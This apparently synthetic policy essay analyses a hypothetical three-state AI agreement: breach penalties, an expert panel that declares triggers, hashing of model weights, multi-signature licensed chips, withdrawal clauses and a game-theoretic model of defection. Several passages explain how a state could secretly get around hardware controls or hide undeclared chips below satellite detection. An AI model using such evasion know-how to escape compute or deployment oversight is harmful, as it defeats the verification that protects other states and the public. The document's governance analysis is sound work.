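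This penalty can harm the public. The Belgian decree, for example, may have protected buyers from bad alarms. The Court has therefore limited the penalty. In *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver argued that his breath test could not be used as evidence because the Netherlands had never notified its rules for the testing device. The Court allowed the evidence because using the device against a driver did not obstruct trade in such devices.

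An AI agreement would need a different penalty. Cancelling a law undoes most of the damage of adopting it early, but a model's release can't be undone once thousands of people have used it. Courts could take away what D earned from the early release. The three legislatures would have to write this penalty into their own laws, as Bush's failed order to Texas showed.

Merger law is a possible guide to how large the penalty should be. American companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the companies must normally wait until 30 days after they supply it. After that, the authorities have to go to court to stop the merger. The maximum American fine for closing a deal early was about $53,000 a day in 2025. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in 2018 it fined the telecoms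 group Altice €124.5 million for taking over a Portuguese company too soon.

In the earlier invented example, D sells $2 billion a month and loses $1.6 billion by waiting 30 days. The American fine would cost it $1.6 million over the same period, a thousandth of what it gains by releasing at once. A fine of 10% of annual turnover would cost it $2.4 billion, so waiting would be cheaper.

### A finding that takes effect unless the parties overturn it

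A standstill is useless if A can avoid starting it, so someone else should declare the trigger. Governments accepted this arrangement for oil after the 1973 embargo. Under the 1974 agreement that founded the International Energy Agency, its secretariat determines whether members' oil supplies have fallen, or will probably fall, by at least 7%. Government representatives review the finding within days. Oil-sharing measures then take effect unless a special majority votes against them, so a country that would have to give up oil can't block them alone.

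The voting rule is worth copying, but the agency's record is less encouraging. Sweden asked for help in 1979 under a related rule for shortages in a single country, and the agency did not activate the sharing system. An outside body may hesitate to declare a trigger when doing so would burden its own members.

An expert panel for AI would need records of chip use to check whether a compute threshold had been crossed, and logs to investigate incidents. To test capabilities, it would need the model itself, without safeguards and with the best available harness. An embedded evaluator could provide much of this.

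The panel must also know that D releases the same model that was tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that software compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code, during the test and again at release. If the hashes differ, D has changed the weights or the code. The tests would run in a sealed part of the chip that hides the weights from the testers and the test questions from D. Scher and Thiergart thought this feasible within one to four years, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

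In the meantime, inspectors could watch D's staff run the tests, which needs no new technology but exposes more of D's secrets. The fingerprint check also has a practical drawback, since even a harmless bug fix changes the fingerprint. The parties would have to agree on which changes require another test.

A will sometimes dispute the panel's finding. In the earlier section on triggers, one positive test raised the probability that D's model was dangerous from 5% to 32%, above the 20% at which the three states together should want a delay. The standstill could therefore start at once, while a second team runs an independent test. If that test is also positive, the probability rises to 81% and the standstill continues. If it is negative, the probability falls back to 5% and D may release the model.

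This procedure would clear about 90 of 140 flagged models early. Four or five of those would be dangerous. The first test had already missed five, so the number of dangerous models released without a full wait would nearly double. The parties would have to decide whether to accept that in order to spare 86 safe models most of the delay.

A might also try to disable the panel instead of disputing its finding. The United States has blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. To prevent this, the clause could keep panel members in office until their successors take office and let an outside official fill any seat that stays empty for 30 days.

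### Chips that need several signatures

Engineers could also build chips that need permission to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that works like a temporary password and unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until the operator gets a new licence.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, explain how several governments could control such chips together. Each chip would have a security processor that checks its activity against a set of rules, with protection against tampering. The rules would change as follows:

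1. The manufacturer builds the public keys of a few major states or blocs, the "approvers", into every device.
2. When the approvers agree on new rules, each signs them with its own private key. The device accepts only rules that carry all the signatures.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, for example three months, which a clock inside the device measures.
4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules in time, a majority of them can extend the old ones.
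5. If nobody extends them, the device locks.

As with the Thor missiles, a government that wants to act alone lacks a key. It would have to break into its own chips or make new ones without the controls. Making new ones takes time, which the other states can use to respond.

These chips are harder to use for enforcing a standstill on deployment than for limiting training. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could quickly restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs. But a chatbot can answer with very little data flow, so D could still serve customers. Their idea of an approved list would suit the A-B-C clause better. Chips would run only models that an international authority has certified, and D's new model would join the list when the standstill ends.

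In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated approved lists and other advanced controls as moderately feasible and estimated that they would take two to five years to develop, which means November 2026 at the earliest. A security processor beside an existing chip could perhaps be ready in under two years. Most of their licensing schemes rely on a regulator or international authority rather than on keys that rival states hold jointly, so the political part of the design is even less developed than the hardware.

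The scheme would also give each key-holder a dangerous amount of power. If every extension needed all the signatures, one state could threaten to shut down everyone's AI industry unless it got what it wanted. Requiring only a majority would prevent that, but two of three approvers could still act together against the third.

The worst case in Aarne and Petrie's analysis is a state that secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows. If they had to find their own way around the controls before they could catch up, the cheating state might gain a decisive lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on checking each other's chips would probably be more stable than agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. If one party cheats on an agreement based on checks, the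 others can stop complying the same day.

They also suggest a minimum level of use that no government can switch off, such as small computing jobs or models already confirmed to be safe. This would protect hospitals and ordinary users in a dispute between key-holders, but it would be very hard to build into early versions.

Chips outside the system are another weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four include switches for disabling chips, and four require approval before training. The proposals pay less attention to finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed for dangerous models falls. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some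 of the remaining 4.5 million belong to known smaller companies or to China, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

Satellites reliably find only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 such chips outside monitored sites. A secret data centre could therefore be hundreds of times over the limit without a satellite spotting it, although informers or electricity records might still reveal it.

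### Leaving the agreement

A party may try to escape these controls by leaving the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, had the same condition but required six months' notice. Both treaties let the state that wants to leave judge whether the condition is met.

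The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, the United States began work on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not dispute its legality. During the notice period, the two countries signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads. The notice didn't change the American decision, but it gave Russia time to negotiate before construction started.

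North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. Many other parties, including the United States, have refused to accept the withdrawal as valid. The treaty's parties have never formally settled the question, and at their next meeting the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that they wouldn't have to. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

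For an agreement that caps the computation used in AI training, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, again only after extraordinary events. Its representative case is a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume development before the outsider overtook it. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

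Four months is short by the standards of other treaties. It is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of them require more. But AI changes faster than the subjects of most treaties. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If the trend continued at four months, task length would grow by these factors during the notice periods of several agreements:

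| Agreement | Notice | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 2 times |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | 8 times |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | 64 times |

Finke's appendix lists six months' notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty requires three. The growth factors assume unrestricted development, so they would be too high under a strict cap on training. They fit the A-B-C clause better because it delays releases and leaves D free to keep training. By the time A had left, D might have a model that could handle tasks twice as long as the model that started the dispute could.

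A long notice period protects B and C, but it also holds A to a promise made about much weaker models. Finke's four months seem a reasonable compromise for A-B-C, though his reasoning about data centres doesn't apply directly. Most importantly, the notice period must be longer than the standstill's waiting period. If A could leave in two weeks, it could give notice on the first day and let D release the model on the fifteenth.

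The exit clause can easily exclude North Korea's one-day argument by providing that a suspended notice lapses and that a new notice restarts the full notice period. The clause should also forbid suspending the agreement. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and so stopped complying without using the three-month withdrawal procedure.

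### The A-B-C clause rewritten

The new version keeps the 30-day wait, fills in the blanks and adds a row for exit. All three states owe the same duties.

| Part | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | State A | Each state, for every developer controlled from its territory, wherever the developer trains or runs its models |
| To whom | States B and C | The other two states, and customers who can rely on the clause in court |
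| Trigger | A model made in A crosses a threshold | A joint panel finds that a model has crossed a threshold with the best available harness |
| Deadline | 72 hours for the notice, none for the consultation | The panel notifies all three states within 24 hours, and consultation starts within three days |
| Disclosure | Not stated | Test results, safeguards and release plan |
| Standstill | External deployment, for 30 days, unless B and C consent | The same, but the 30 days start when disclosure is complete and end early if a second test is negative |
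| Exceptions | None | Up to 50 named outside testers, and emergency shutdowns |
| Consequence of breach | Not stated | A fine of 10% of turnover, and customers in all three states owe nothing for the model for six months after its first release anywhere |
| Exit | Not stated | Four months' notice, which doesn't end a standstill already under way |

Once the necessary chips exist, data centres in the three states could serve customers only with models on a signed list. During the standstill, adding D's model to the list would require signatures from all three states. After the standstill, A's signature alone would be enough, so that B and C do not gain a permanent veto.

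Suppose the panel flags D's model on 1 March and D completes its disclosure on 4 March. The second test takes a week. If it is negative, D may release the model on 11 March. If it is positive, D must wait until 3 April, and B and C have until then to patch their systems and press for changes.

D might release the model on 10 March anyway. A's authorities should fine it $2.4 billion, but they may be reluctant to punish their own national champion. The payment rule doesn't depend on them, and each customer has a good reason to invoke it. If customers in B and C buy a third of what D sells, D could lose about $0.67 billion a month, or $4 billion over six months. The words "first release anywhere" stop D from selling only in A until the standstill ends and then collecting full payment in B and C.

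As in the first version, D may use the model internally during the 30 days, and it can release the model on 3 April even if B and C object.

Moving the training to a subsidiary in E no longer helps D, but its founders could leave and start a new company there. D could also secretly serve customers in E from undeclared chips, though a popular product is hard to hide. Persuading A to withdraw would help D only with later models. If A gave notice on 1 March, its withdrawal would take effect on 1 July, three months after the wait had ended.

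### Whether a leading state would sign

The main objection to the new clause is that A would never accept it. Strong states have usually preferred shallow promises, and the US executive order of June 2026 rejected official clearance of models even by the American government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own draft would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it doesn't exist. Similarly, no state with nuclear weapons has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, requires 12 months' notice to leave and blocks withdrawal during an armed conflict. These states would probably have stayed out whatever the exit terms, because the ban would require them to give up their arsenals.

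A narrow scope makes the A-B-C clause much cheaper. With the earlier error rates, the first test flags 14% of new models, and the second clears about two thirds of those after a week. A flagged model would wait 15 days on average. Since a 30-day wait costs A $2 billion, that comes to about $1 billion per flagged model, or $140 million for each new model that D develops.

In return, B and C could agree to accept the panel's tests. Suppose each would otherwise hold every new model for its own 30-day review, which would cost D about $0.5 billion in lost business. With this concession, A would gain more from the agreement than it lost. D would also have to satisfy only the panel, which its lawyers might welcome.

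Other benefits give the leading state less reason to join. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would withhold the most advanced chips from countries that don't take part. This gives B and C a strong reason to join, but not A if it already controls the chips. Promises of future benefits are also hard to enforce, a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* notes in deals to share the gains from AI. Dropping a national review avoids this problem, because D benefits with each release, and B and C can reinstate the review if A stops cooperating.

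For the United States and China, the most valuable benefit would be each other's restraint. Aarne and Petrie modelled two blocs that can keep to an agreement or break it to win the race. They concluded that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in, under moderate assumptions about the other values. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each bloc, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the bloc that defects first wins 75% of the time when there is no catastrophe, and c is the probability of catastrophe, defecting pays when

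0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c) > 1, or c < 11%

The result depends on what leaders believe, whatever the real risk may be. For a president who considers the danger a hoax, c is close to zero and breaking the agreement is worth about 1.1, slightly more than keeping it. This holds only if he also expects that the other bloc couldn't respond quickly. If early detection cut the defector's chance of winning to 60%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.9 to him, even with no risk of catastrophe.
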